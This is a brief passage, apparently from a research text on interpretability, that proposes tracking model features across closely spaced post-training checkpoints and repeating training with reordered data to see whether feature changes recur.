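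A developer could investigate this by saving closely spaced checkpoints during post-training and measuring each feature's activation and causal effect at each checkpoint. Repeating post-training from the same base model with the data in several different orders would show whether the changes recur and happen at the same point in training.
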